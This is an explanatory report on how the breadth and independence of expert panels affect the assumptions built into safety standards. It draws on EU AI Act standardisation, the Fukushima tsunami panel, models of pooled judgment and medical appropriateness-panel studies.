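# How the composition of expert panels shapes the assumptions in safety standards

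## How a safety standard gets its assumptions

A safety standard is a written set of requirements that a product, structure or organisation must meet to count as acceptably safe. Engineers follow standards when they build sea walls, dams and nuclear reactors, and companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to follow standards too. Panels of experts write most standards, usually within a standards body or public agency.

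A safety standard's requirements rest on assumptions about which hazards can occur, how severe they can get, and how people behave around the product. For example, a rule that a sea wall must be six metres high makes sense only if water above six metres is impossible or rare enough to accept, and a panel has to decide whether it is. A panel with members from more disciplines, or with fewer ties to the people who pay for the wall, might have decided differently, but this is hard to test.

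### From proposal to publication

Standards bodies differ in their procedures, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* finds six common stages, beginning with a proposal that must show the work is needed. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, whose members are national standards bodies, those that participate in the relevant committee have three months to vote on a proposal. A simple majority must approve it, and at least five must actively support it and nominate experts. The committee then usually sets up a working group, which writes and revises drafts until its experts agree. The parent committee comments and votes on the result. Every ISO member body then has three months to comment and vote on the text, and a two-month ballot on the final version follows. In each of the last two ballots, the text passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating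 members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

Nominees from a handful of countries may write the first draft of a standard, while many more countries vote on the final text. Those voters can send the text back, but the final ballot is a yes or no on a finished document. If the working group never considered a hazard, the document won't mention it, and voters can object only if they notice the omission.

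A recent European standard, EN 18286, went through a similar process and then acquired legal force. It sets requirements for quality management systems, the procedures by which companies that provide high-risk AI systems govern, document and check their work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard in support of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, and gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses. CEN and CENELEC are private European standards organisations that set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Commission, the EU's executive, formally requested AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025, according to its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

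The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that experts apply to join JTC 21 through national standards bodies. The committee's working group on "operational aspects" drafted EN 18286, and the draft went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed from the beginning. A later iTeh Standards catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, gives 11 June 2026 as the closing date of the formal vote. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal.

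### Where the assumptions enter

A panel's scope is set first, and someone other than the experts may propose it. That scope can exclude a hazard without anyone miscalculating the risk. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter from the Japanese government's investigation of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, describes how Japan's Central Disaster Management Council convened a panel of experts 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006 to study earthquakes along the ocean trenches off northern Japan. At the second meeting, the council's secretariat proposed planning for zones with a record of large earthquakes and putting off a decision on zones without one. The panel's report left out a type of tsunami-producing earthquake that another government body had judged in 2002 to be possible off Fukushima.

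An invented case shows how the later choices build on scope. A panel must set the height of sea walls along a stretch of coast. It has 60 years of tide-gauge readings, with a highest level of 3.1 metres. A geologist could add that layers of sand far inland point to a flood of about 5 metres some three centuries ago. Do the sand layers count as data? Suppose floods of that size have a 1 in 300 chance of occurring in any year, independently of other years. The probability that a 60-year record contains none is then

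$$(1 - 1/300)^{60} \approx 0.82.$$

A gauge record with no five-metre floods is weak evidence that one won't happen, and a wall that stands for 60 years has about an 18 per cent chance of facing at least one.

Next the panel adds a margin for error. A margin of 20 per cent gives a wall of 3.7 metres if the panel uses only the gauge record, and 6 metres if it includes the older flood. Even if a cautious panel using only the gauge record raised the margin to 50 per cent, its wall would reach only 4.65 metres, lower than the flood that left the sand. A margin covers uncertainty about the events a panel has considered, but does much less to protect against an event it has left out.

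These choices produce the design basis, which is the most severe event that a structure or system must be designed to withstand. Engineers who apply the standard build to it and seldom have reason to reconsider it. A wall that meets a design basis of 3.7 metres complies fully with the standard even if the sea rises to 5 metres.

The panel also has to choose an evaluation criterion, the test, threshold or scoring rule for judging compliance or safety. For example, it might require a scale model of a wall to survive a thousand identical waves in a laboratory tank. The panel is then assuming that a wall which passes will also hold in a real storm, with uneven waves, floating debris and foundations that have eroded for thirty years. EN 18286 involves a similar but less direct assumption. An assessor applying it examines a company's procedures, so the result bears on safety only to the extent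 that good procedures lead to safe AI systems.

Even a definition can carry an assumption. Before EN 18286 existed, the Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, could serve the same purpose. It decided not to use the standard because it differed fundamentally from the AI Act in how it defined "risk" and in the overall purpose of the management system. A company could therefore have followed every clause of ISO/IEC 42001 without managing what the law was meant to address.

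### Drafting panels and review panels

A drafting panel writes a standard, or the guidance that serves as one. A review panel judges a draft, design or assessment that other people have made. Public descriptions of "the experts" behind a standard often fail to distinguish them, although the two panels deal with the assumptions at different stages.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) develops its safety standards for nuclear installations in nine steps, usually spread over two to three years, according to the Fukushima investigation. Drafting is the fourth step. Before it starts, a specialist committee and then the Commission on Safety Standards, which sits above the committees, must approve a plan for the document. After drafting, the specialist committee reviews the text, member states comment, the committee reviews the revised version, and the commission approves it before the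 agency's Board of Governors or Director General signs off. The approvals before drafting matter because they give reviewers a say on the document's scope while it is still easy to change.

Outside the standards bodies, the Commission is the main reviewer of the AI standards. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21 without voting or drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards using a checklist that covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible and appropriate. They found problems of detail, structure and scope. The Commission also says it will assess whether the finished standards guarantee enough protection, but it holds that it may not interfere in technical content as long as a standard meets its legal objectives. Under this arrangement, a precise, repeatable test of the wrong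 thing is harder to catch than a vague test, because the reviewer needs a competing view of the hazard as well as a close reading of the draft.

Much depends on this review because, as Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, standards bodies could in theory adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Such a text would have no effect under the AI Act unless the Commission cited it.

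### Breadth and independence

Breadth is the range of disciplines and kinds of experience on a panel. Independence is freedom from financial, career or institutional ties to those the standard binds. A panel can have either without the other, though people who call for "better" panels often want both.

Suppose a port company will have to pay for the sea wall. One panel consists of a hydraulic engineer, a geologist, a historian, an emergency planner and an economist, all of whom work for the company or depend on it for contracts. The panel covers a broad range of fields, and its geologist knows about the sand layers, but every member has a reason to find them inconclusive. A second panel consists of five professors of hydraulic engineering who have never taken money from a port and never expect to. They have no motive to ignore the old flood, but they all learned to estimate floods from tide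 gauges, and none of them knows how to interpret sediment. Both panels may settle on 3.7 metres. Adding a geologist would help only the second panel, because the first already has that expertise.

ISO says that members of its working groups act as "independent experts", meaning that they do not sit as national delegates. An engineer can therefore be independent in ISO's sense while working for a company that makes the product in question, which is the closest possible tie as this report uses the term.

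### How the choice binds people who never saw it

A standard is usually voluntary when the standards body publishes it. It becomes binding when a public authority writes it into law, most simply through a regulation that names the standard or copies its requirements. American regulators commonly incorporate private standards by reference, so a rule can require a firm to follow a text that the rule does not reproduce. The IAEA's standards become binding in a similar way. Member states are free to leave them out of national regulation, but if a state adopts them, the requirements that the agency expresses with "shall" become duties under that state's law.

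The European Union has a less direct mechanism. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to give technical detail to a law. Once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law (the "presumption of conformity"). Article 40 of the AI Act limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). For EN 18286, that is the Article 17 duty to run a quality management system (law firm Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

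A company may still comply in some other way, but it must then show that its system conforms. If it follows the standard, the authorities must prove that the system does not conform, an advantage few firms will turn down. The law had also come to depend on the panels' timetable. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* reports that legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were late.

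The people whom an AI hiring system sorts, or who live behind the sea wall, take no part in setting the standard, but they can hope to read it. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards, since these form part of EU law. But the Commission maintains that drafts, minutes and agendas are not law and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The European Ombudsman replied in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. In November she pressed the point in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Someone who thinks a design basis is too low may therefore be able to read the number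 without learning who argued for it or which alternatives were considered.

### Did the panel cause the assumption?

A panel's composition affected a standard's assumptions if a broader or more independent panel, writing at the same time and from the same available knowledge, would have made different ones. Nobody can observe both versions of the standard. When a narrow panel writes a standard and an assumption in it fails, it is unsafe to conclude that the panel's narrowness caused the failure, because panels do not form at random.

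Narrow panels can produce more bad standards than broad ones even when narrowness does no harm. Suppose 100 narrow panels and 100 broad ones each write one standard, and that 40 per cent of standards in young fields rest on a bad assumption, compared with 10 per cent in mature fields, whatever the panel's breadth. Young fields have few specialists to call on, so suppose also that 80 of the narrow panels work in young fields, but only 20 of the broad ones. The narrow panels will then produce 34 bad standards, more than twice the broad panels' 16, entirely because more of them work in young fields.

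The bias can also go in the opposite direction. An agency that faces a disputed hazard may assemble an unusually broad panel because the problem is hard, and broad panels will then have a poor record even if breadth helps. Or an official who already favours an assumption may pick members who share it. The panel's composition will then match its assumption, but the official's preference explains both. A rule that only adds disciplines would not prevent this, because the official could still choose like-minded people from each.

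The Commission rejected a conflict-of-interest rule for JTC 21 because, it said, the rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their technical knowledge. It also acknowledged that groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment struggle with the length and cost of the work. If people with ties to industry tend to know the product best and can best afford to attend, comparing panels with and without such ties partly compares their members' knowledge and ability to keep participating. Outsiders could hardly make this comparison for JTC 21, because the committee's online platform lists no affiliation for each expert other than the national body that appointed them.

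Experiments deal with selection most directly. A researcher randomly assigns people to panels of different composition, gives every panel the same evidence and compares their conclusions. Experiments are less realistic, however, because volunteers in a short study face no pressure from a regulator or an employer. Comparing two real panels that answered the same safety question keeps the stakes real, but whoever chose the members may have had reasons that also shaped the answers. Statistical comparisons of many panels can adjust for the difficulty of the field if someone recorded it. They are more convincing when seats change for reasons unrelated to the matter under discussion, for instance because a body has adopted a balance rule, which limits the share of seats or votes any one interest may hold. Theory can be used to work out when an additional expert should reduce error and when that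 expert would only repeat the others' error, but it cannot establish what happened on any actual panel.

Accident inquiries are biased because investigators study the standards that failed, not the narrow panels whose assumptions held. The operator of Fukushima had relied on a tsunami method from Japan's society of civil engineers, so the accident was bound to draw attention to the membership of the group that developed it. But an inquiry can establish whether the panel knew of the warning, which a data set rarely records. If the evidence was in the journals of a discipline not represented on the panel, and no member knew of it, lack of breadth is a plausible cause. If a member presented the evidence and the others set it aside, the explanation must be the members' ties, the way the panel reached decisions, or an honest misjudgement of uncertain data.

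## What the theory of pooled judgment predicts

A pooled judgment is an answer a group reaches by combining its members' views, whether by averaging their estimates, voting or working on the problem together. Each method has its own mathematical models.

### The effective number of experts

Suppose $n$ experts estimate the same quantity, such as the height of the largest wave that will reach a stretch of coast. Each estimate equals the truth plus an error. Over many questions, each expert's errors average zero, and the squares of those errors average $\sigma^2$, the variance. The errors of any two experts have correlation $r$. When $r=0$, knowing one expert's error does not help predict the other's, and when $r=1$, both experts always make the same error.

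The variance of the sum of the errors consists of $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the panel's average:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

If $m$ experts had uncorrelated errors, their average would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of experts, the number of fully independent experts whose average would be as precise as the actual panel's:

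$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

When $r$ is positive, the equivalent number of independent experts never exceeds $1/r$. At $r=0.5$, thirty experts are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than two. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and concluded that a set of dependent sources carries the same information as a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

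"Independent" here describes the experts' errors and has nothing directly to do with their employers.

The ceiling exists because each error has a part that all the experts share, with variance $r\sigma^2$, and a personal part, with variance $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Averaging shrinks the personal part but not the shared part. A panel can therefore gain more by changing which fields its members come from than by adding members. The table uses invented correlations of 0.6 between experts in the same field and 0.1 between experts in different fields.

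| Panel | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|
| 12 from one field | 1.6 |
| 24 from one field | 1.6 |
| 10 from one field, 1 from each of two others | 2.1 |
| The same 12, with each field's average counted once | 2.8 |
| 4 from each of three fields | 3.3 |

Doubling the size of a single-field panel adds almost nothing to the effective number of independent judgments, while dividing the same twelve seats equally among three fields doubles that number. Two outsiders on a panel with ten members from one field add little, unless the panel gives each field's view equal weight.

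An outsider can improve a panel's average estimate even if she is much less accurate than the other members. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines what one more expert adds when her views are correlated with those of the existing experts. If her errors are instead uncorrelated with those of the twelve single-field experts, adding her estimate to the plain average improves it as long as her typical error is less than about four times theirs. If the twelve were also independent of one another, she would help only if her typical error were less than about 1.4 times theirs. Both results assume that her errors average zero, and the limits would be different if the panel weighted members by past accuracy.

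Experts' errors often correlate because the experts have used the same evidence. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this case. Suppose each of twelve experts bases an estimate on ten equally informative records, six that all twelve have used and four that nobody else has seen. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.6, and averaging their estimates again gives the precision of 1.6 experts. But the panel holds 54 different records, and if the members pool these and weight them equally, they reach the precision of 5.4 experts. The ceiling of $1/r$ applies to panels that pool only their conclusions, so a panel that examines its members' evidence can do better than one that averages their opinions.

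### A bias that every member shares

So far each expert's errors have averaged out to zero over many questions. Suppose instead that everyone on the panel tends to miss in the same direction by an amount $b$, perhaps because a common method understates rare waves or a common client prefers low walls. The expected squared error of the average is then

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(n-1)r].$$

The first term does not contain $n$. If every member's estimate tends to be 2 metres too low, and their remaining errors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 square metre, a panel of three has an expected squared error of about 4.33 square metres, and a panel of 300 has about 4.003. The larger panel's average will vary less, but it will still be about 2 metres too low.

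If a fraction $t$ of the panel has the bias, the average is off by $tb$, so replacing half the members with unbiased ones cuts the error from 2 metres to 1. Members with opposite biases can also offset each other, which is one argument for a balance rule, but they cancel exactly only if the biases and the numbers of seats happen to match.

### Error and spread

A second formula applies to any single set of estimates and needs no assumption about probability. Write $x_i$ for each estimate, $\bar{x}$ for their average and $\theta$ for the truth. Then

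$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2.$$

The squared error of a panel's average estimate equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. This follows from splitting each member's error into the difference between their estimate and the panel's average and the difference between that average and the truth, then squaring and averaging across members. The cross terms vanish because differences from an average sum to zero.

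Suppose the largest wave will be 14 metres high, and the three members of a panel estimate 5, 6 and 7 metres. The table shows what happens when a fourth member joins.

| Estimates (metres) | Average | Members' average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 64.7 | 0.7 | 64 |
| 5, 6, 7, 14 | 8 | 48.5 | 12.5 | 36 |
| 5, 6, 7, 2 | 5 | 84.5 | 3.5 | 81 |
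| 5, 6, 7, 30 | 12 | 112.5 | 108.5 | 4 |

A member who knows the right answer cuts the squared error from 64 to 36, but the panel's figure is still 6 metres too low. A member who says 2 metres also increases the spread of estimates, but makes the panel's figure less accurate. A member who says 30 metres improves the figure most, because that estimate errs in the opposite direction, even though it is further from the truth than anyone else's. The panel could not tell from the estimates alone which of these members it had added.

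The identity therefore gives no reason to seek disagreement for its own sake. The spread and the members' average error depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes this objection to popular uses of the identity. In his two-person example, the spread more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. He criticises the economist Scott Page for suggesting in a lecture that a large collective error requires little diversity, but acknowledges that Page avoids the mistake in a later book.

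The formula also applies only to panels that average their members' estimates. If the panel with estimates of 5, 6, 7 and 14 metres uses the median instead, its answer is 6.5 metres. If it adopts a figure that most members can accept, the answer may stay at 6 metres and the fourth member's view may go into a footnote.

### Votes and the jury theorem

Some questions before a panel have yes-or-no answers, such as whether a fault can produce a tsunami. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet studied juries that settle such questions by majority vote. His jury theorem applies when members vote independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. A majority of an odd-numbered jury of three or more is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each member is right 60 per cent of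 the time, a majority of eleven is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. Enlarging the jury makes it more likely to be wrong if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time.

Correlated votes weaken the result. Suppose a field's standard method is sound on 80 per cent of questions, where each member has a 70 per cent chance of being right. On the other 20 per cent it is unsound, and each member's chance falls to 20 per cent. Members are still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the majority on a panel of 101 is now right about 80 per cent of the time, and a larger panel can do no better, because on a fifth of the questions adding members makes a wrong majority more likely.

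The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the majority in a large jury is still almost certain to be right if the average covariance between votes is small enough. For smaller groups, Kaniovski (2008) proved that positive correlation makes a jury of equally competent members less reliable. Adding members to such a jury can make it less reliable until it passes a certain size. If forty national bodies vote on a finished standard but most of them rely on the drafters' account of the hazard, the result gives much less assurance than forty separate judgments would.

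### Can diverse groups beat able ones?

Experts on a panel also build on each other's work. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model this as a search for the best solution to a shared problem. Each problem solver in the model is a rule that starts from one solution and moves to better ones until it can't find an improvement. The group stops only at a solution that no member can improve, so a member who is mediocre alone can be valuable by improving solutions that the others can't. In *Making the Difference*, Page distinguishes this from the benefit of diversifying a portfolio, because tools can achieve more in combination than they do separately.

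In their simulation, Hong and Page placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three different step lengths in a fixed order, each between 1 and 20 places. It tried its steps in that order, moved whenever one led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. The next solver then started from that point. Over 50 trials, the ten best individual solvers out of 6,840 reached an average value of 93.52 as a group, while ten solvers picked at random reached 96.08.

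The best solvers tended to resemble each other and got stuck in similar places. In a version with steps of up to 12 places, the random group's lead over the best solvers shrank from about 2 points to 0.9 when the groups grew from ten members to twenty, because the larger group of best solvers was more varied.

Their theorem generalises the idea under four assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
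- No solver can find the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution short of the best, some solver moves away from it.
- One solver has the highest average performance.

Hong and Page concluded that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms the same number of top performers chosen from a larger pool.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson disputed both parts of the argument. She gave a counterexample in which two solutions have equal value and the solvers move between them without reaching the best one. The theorem fails unless all solutions have different values. Once corrected, she argued, it is trivial. She illustrated the proof with six solvers chosen by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick each solver at least once, so the random group contains everyone. Ten thousand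 rolls will pick the best solver more than fifty times, so the "fifty best" are fifty copies of one solver, which the model treats as no better than a single copy. The whole pool unsurprisingly beats one of its members. Real experts are not copies of one another, and they can divide up work.

Thompson also reran the simulation. Groups chosen for maximum diversity, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the experiment showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

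Two philosophical replies defended the original result. Daniel Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called Thompson's objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but saw considerable value in her discussion of randomisation. He also argued that a tie-breaking rule would repair the theorem. Romaniega answers that breaking the tie only selects one of the two inferior solutions, and that nobody can then move from it to the best one.

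In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer argued that diversity explains the simulation's results and should be measured more carefully. Hong and Page's measure supports his point because it compares steps position by position. It counts a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both check the same three distances and get stuck at exactly the same points. Thompson's maximally diverse groups could therefore have included members who had little to add to one another, and their poor results may reflect the measure more than diversity itself.

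Thompson is right that the theorem cannot guide hiring, since its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. The simulation shows that a varied group can win on one artificial problem, not that it usually will. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated and analysed Hong and Page's models, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models provide no reliable evidence of when it does. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups tend to be more varied than expert groups when the problem has many false peaks and many possible ways to search.

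Romaniega also offers a reversed theorem, in which an able group beats a diverse one. The diverse group contains one member who makes one solution worse, and the group stops working when members undo each other's changes. The able group still has someone who can improve every inferior solution, so its success also follows from the assumptions. In both theorems, a group succeeds if some member can make progress wherever the others are stuck. For a sea wall, that person might be a geologist, who is useful because she has a skill the engineers lack, such as dating a layer of sand.

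### What the models leave out

All these models assume that someone has already decided what question the panel will answer. If the panel's scope leaves out an earthquake zone, as it did at Japan's disaster council, the members can average their estimates perfectly and still miss a tsunami from that zone. A broader panel helps with this problem only if its members can change the scope.

The models also leave out the effect of a first draft, although one member of a working group often writes down a number before the others comment. If one of twelve experts with uncorrelated errors drafts the figure, and each of the others moves halfway from her own estimate towards it, the average of their final figures is only as precise as that of 3.2 independent experts. If everyone defers completely, the average is only as precise as one expert's estimate, however many disciplines the panel includes.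 Structured elicitation, in which experts record their estimates before discussing them, aims to limit this loss of precision.

Adding members also has drawbacks. Some know too little for their errors to centre on the truth, and the generous allowance for inaccurate outsiders then no longer holds. *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may be a poor choice for complex problems whose answers are hard to show to be correct. It also cites earlier work on free-riding, groupthink and the difficulty of coordination. Hong and Page acknowledged that their model leaves out communication and learning, and that people who see a problem very differently may struggle to understand each other's solutions.

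Finally, the members of these model groups agree on what counts as a better answer. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* points out that scientists with the same evidence may still disagree about the value of an approach. Members of a safety panel can similarly disagree about how much risk to accept. A resident and a port company can agree on the chance of a 14-metre wave but want different walls. Averaging their preferences would not bring the panel closer to any true value.

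### Separate predictions for breadth and independence

A broader panel should help most when its members bring different evidence or methods, because their errors are then less correlated. The gain should be large for the first few experts from a new field and small for later ones. The gain should also depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems. Broadening a panel should therefore improve its list of hazards or its estimate of the largest wave more than its calculation of whether a given wall will withstand that wave.

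The theory predicts that broader panels will make more accurate assumptions across many standards, but not that they will be more cautious. On any one standard, an assumption could change in either direction. A geologist may raise the design basis by finding traces of an old flood, or lower it by showing that a storm left sand that had been attributed to a flood.

If panel members depend on the company that pays for the wall, their errors should lean towards cheaper walls. Replacing them with independent members should raise the average height. Adding more members with such ties, even from other disciplines, should not remove this bias. If a panel with these ties made a wrong assumption that cost its sponsor money, the ties are a poor explanation for the error.

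Breadth and independence can overlap, since experts with the same employer may share data as well as a motive, and a whole discipline may share a bias that no one paid for. Researchers can seldom distinguish these causes from one wrong number, but they can do so from repeated answers by panels with different members if they record the size and direction of each error.

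## Experiments that gave the same evidence to different panels

The closest examples of panels with different members answering the same questions come from medicine. Since the 1980s, researchers have convened panels of doctors to decide which patients should have a given treatment, and some have put the same questions to panels, or groups within a panel, whose members had different training. Most used the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed with the University of California, Los Angeles. The panels' decisions resemble evaluation criteria in a safety standard, because other people can use them to judge whether a doctor was right to operate.

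### From private ratings to a criterion

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes the method's steps. Researchers first review the literature on a procedure, including weaker studies where randomised trials are missing, so that every panellist has the same evidence. Meanwhile, clinicians and researchers write a list of scenarios that describe types of patient by symptoms, medical history and test results. One scenario for heart surgery specifies severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment, disease in two arteries, a weakened heart, a very positive stress test, and low to moderate surgical risk. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios to more than 3,000.

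The researchers then recruit seven to fifteen experts, often nine, usually with nominations from medical societies. Each expert privately rates every scenario from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the expected benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means that harms and benefits are about equal or that the expert can't tell. Panellists must imagine an average patient, doctor and hospital, and ignore cost.

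Next the panel meets for a day or two. Members see their own ratings beside the spread of everyone's, and a moderator steers the discussion towards the scenarios they disagree on. Members may also change the list of scenarios. An early panel on carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes, started with 675 scenarios and rated 864 after its discussion. Members then rate every scenario again in private, and they need not agree.

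The second ratings determine the criterion. The procedure is appropriate for a scenario if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls between. It is also uncertain, whatever the median, if the members disagree too much. On a nine-member panel, disagreement is classically defined as at least three members rating the scenario 1 to 3 and at least three rating it 7 to 9.

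Under this rule, replacing one panel member can change the criterion. Suppose six surgeons rate an operation 8 and three other doctors rate it 3. The median is 8, but the three low ratings mean the scenario is classed as uncertain. If a seventh surgeon who also rates it 8 replaces one of the other doctors, only two low ratings remain and the operation is classed as appropriate. Rounding also matters, because a panel with an even number of members can have a median of 6.5. Most researchers count this as appropriate, a convention that Fitch and colleagues acknowledge favours doctors' freedom to operate.

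### Surgeons, cardiologists and chiropractors

Two early studies compared single-discipline panels with mixed ones. Lucian Leape and colleagues (1992) compared a surgical panel with a mixed panel on carotid surgery. Coulter, Adams and Shekelle (1995), in *Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels*, compared a panel of chiropractors with a panel of chiropractors and medical doctors on spinal manipulation for low back pain. Fitch and colleagues, summarising both studies, report that the single-discipline panels rated more scenarios as appropriate than the mixed panels did. But each study had only one panel of each kind, so neither could separate the effect of discipline from the effect of the particular people who served. RAND also ran the panels in the chiropractic study in different years, 1990 and 1991.

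Other researchers compared members of the same mixed panel, who had all read the same review and heard the same discussion. In the mid-1990s, James Kahan and colleagues found that doctors who performed a procedure gave it the highest average ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors.

Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, compared the ratings of the three vascular surgeons on a nine-member panel with those of its six other doctors. The panel had rated the appropriateness of surgery in 782 scenarios involving an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling in the body's main artery. The surgeons' ratings averaged 5.1 and the others' 4.5, a difference hidden by the panel's combined ratings. The gap was wider, 6.8 against 5.8, on 221 scenarios that the panel also rated for necessity,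 a stricter test of whether failing to offer the operation would be improper care. The surgeons also agreed more closely with the guidelines of their own professional societies.

In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments of the Appropriateness* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001), a panel of 13 surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rated 842 scenarios for two treatments of blocked heart arteries: bypass surgery, which surgeons perform, and angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens the artery from inside. The surgeons rated bypass surgery higher than the cardiologists did and angioplasty lower, so they did not simply favour treatment in general. Nationality had no such consistent effect, although the Spanish members rated angioplasty above the average for three of the four heart conditions.

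Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, reviewed 22 studies that compared participants within groups and 30 that compared groups. Specialty was the only characteristic for which they found much general evidence of an effect. They recommended mixed panels because such panels can consider a wider range of opinions, which is a weaker claim than saying they are right more often.

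### An experiment with planned groups

A research programme in England deliberately varied the membership of its groups. In *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) analysed the programme's 346 participants, who served in 20 groups. Half the groups contained only general practitioners (GPs), and half mixed GPs with mental health professionals. All the groups rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain: cognitive behavioural therapy, behavioural therapy, brief psychodynamic therapy and antidepressants.

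Sixteen of the groups met in person. The researchers gave half of these groups a literature review, and told half to assume ideal resources and half to assume the health service's real ones. They ran two groups for every combination of membership, review and resources. The other four groups worked by post. The researchers invited doctors from national random samples, but only 5.8 per cent of the GPs and 15.5 per cent of the mental health professionals invited to the meetings took part, so the participants were unusually willing.

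The largest differences were again between professions, and the table shows them beside the gaps from the two heart and artery panels. The English figures apply to patients with chronic fatigue syndrome and come from the statistical model Carpenter and colleagues fitted to the first ratings.

| Study | Comparison | Treatment | Gap in average rating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrin and colleagues | Vascular surgeons minus other doctors | Aneurysm surgery | +0.6 |
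| Bernstein and colleagues | Surgeons minus cardiologists | Bypass surgery | +0.59 to +0.69 |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Surgeons minus cardiologists | Angioplasty | −0.64 to −1.22 |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Mental health professionals minus GPs | Cognitive behavioural therapy | +1.2 |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Mental health professionals minus GPs | Behavioural therapy | +0.6 |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Mental health professionals minus GPs | Brief psychodynamic therapy | −0.3 |
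| Carpenter and colleagues | Mental health professionals minus GPs | Antidepressants | −0.3 |

Seeing the group's ratings, and in most groups discussing them, did little to narrow the largest gap, which was between mental health professionals and GPs over cognitive behavioural therapy. Participants' second ratings moved towards their group's median by about 0.3 points for every point by which their first ratings had differed from it. However, the mental health professionals also shifted slightly more in favour of the therapy than the GPs did. Together, these effects imply that the gap shrank only from about 1.2 points to about 1.0.

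The programme's researchers also compared the verdicts of the 16 groups that met with the published research, and found that they agreed on only 51 per cent of 192 scenarios. Agreement was more likely in groups that had received the literature review, and in groups made up only of GPs than in those that included a second profession. This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that broader panels are automatically more accurate. The questions were unusual, though, because the researchers had chosen conditions for which common practice in Britain was at odds with the evidence. They also broadened the groups with only one kind of specialist.

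Carpenter and colleagues also point out that many of the older studies wrongly treated each rating as an independent observation. A surgeon who likes an operation will tend to rate it highly in hundreds of scenarios, so three surgeons who rate 782 scenarios don't supply 2,346 independent opinions. Treating the ratings as independent makes a gap between specialties look more certain than it is.

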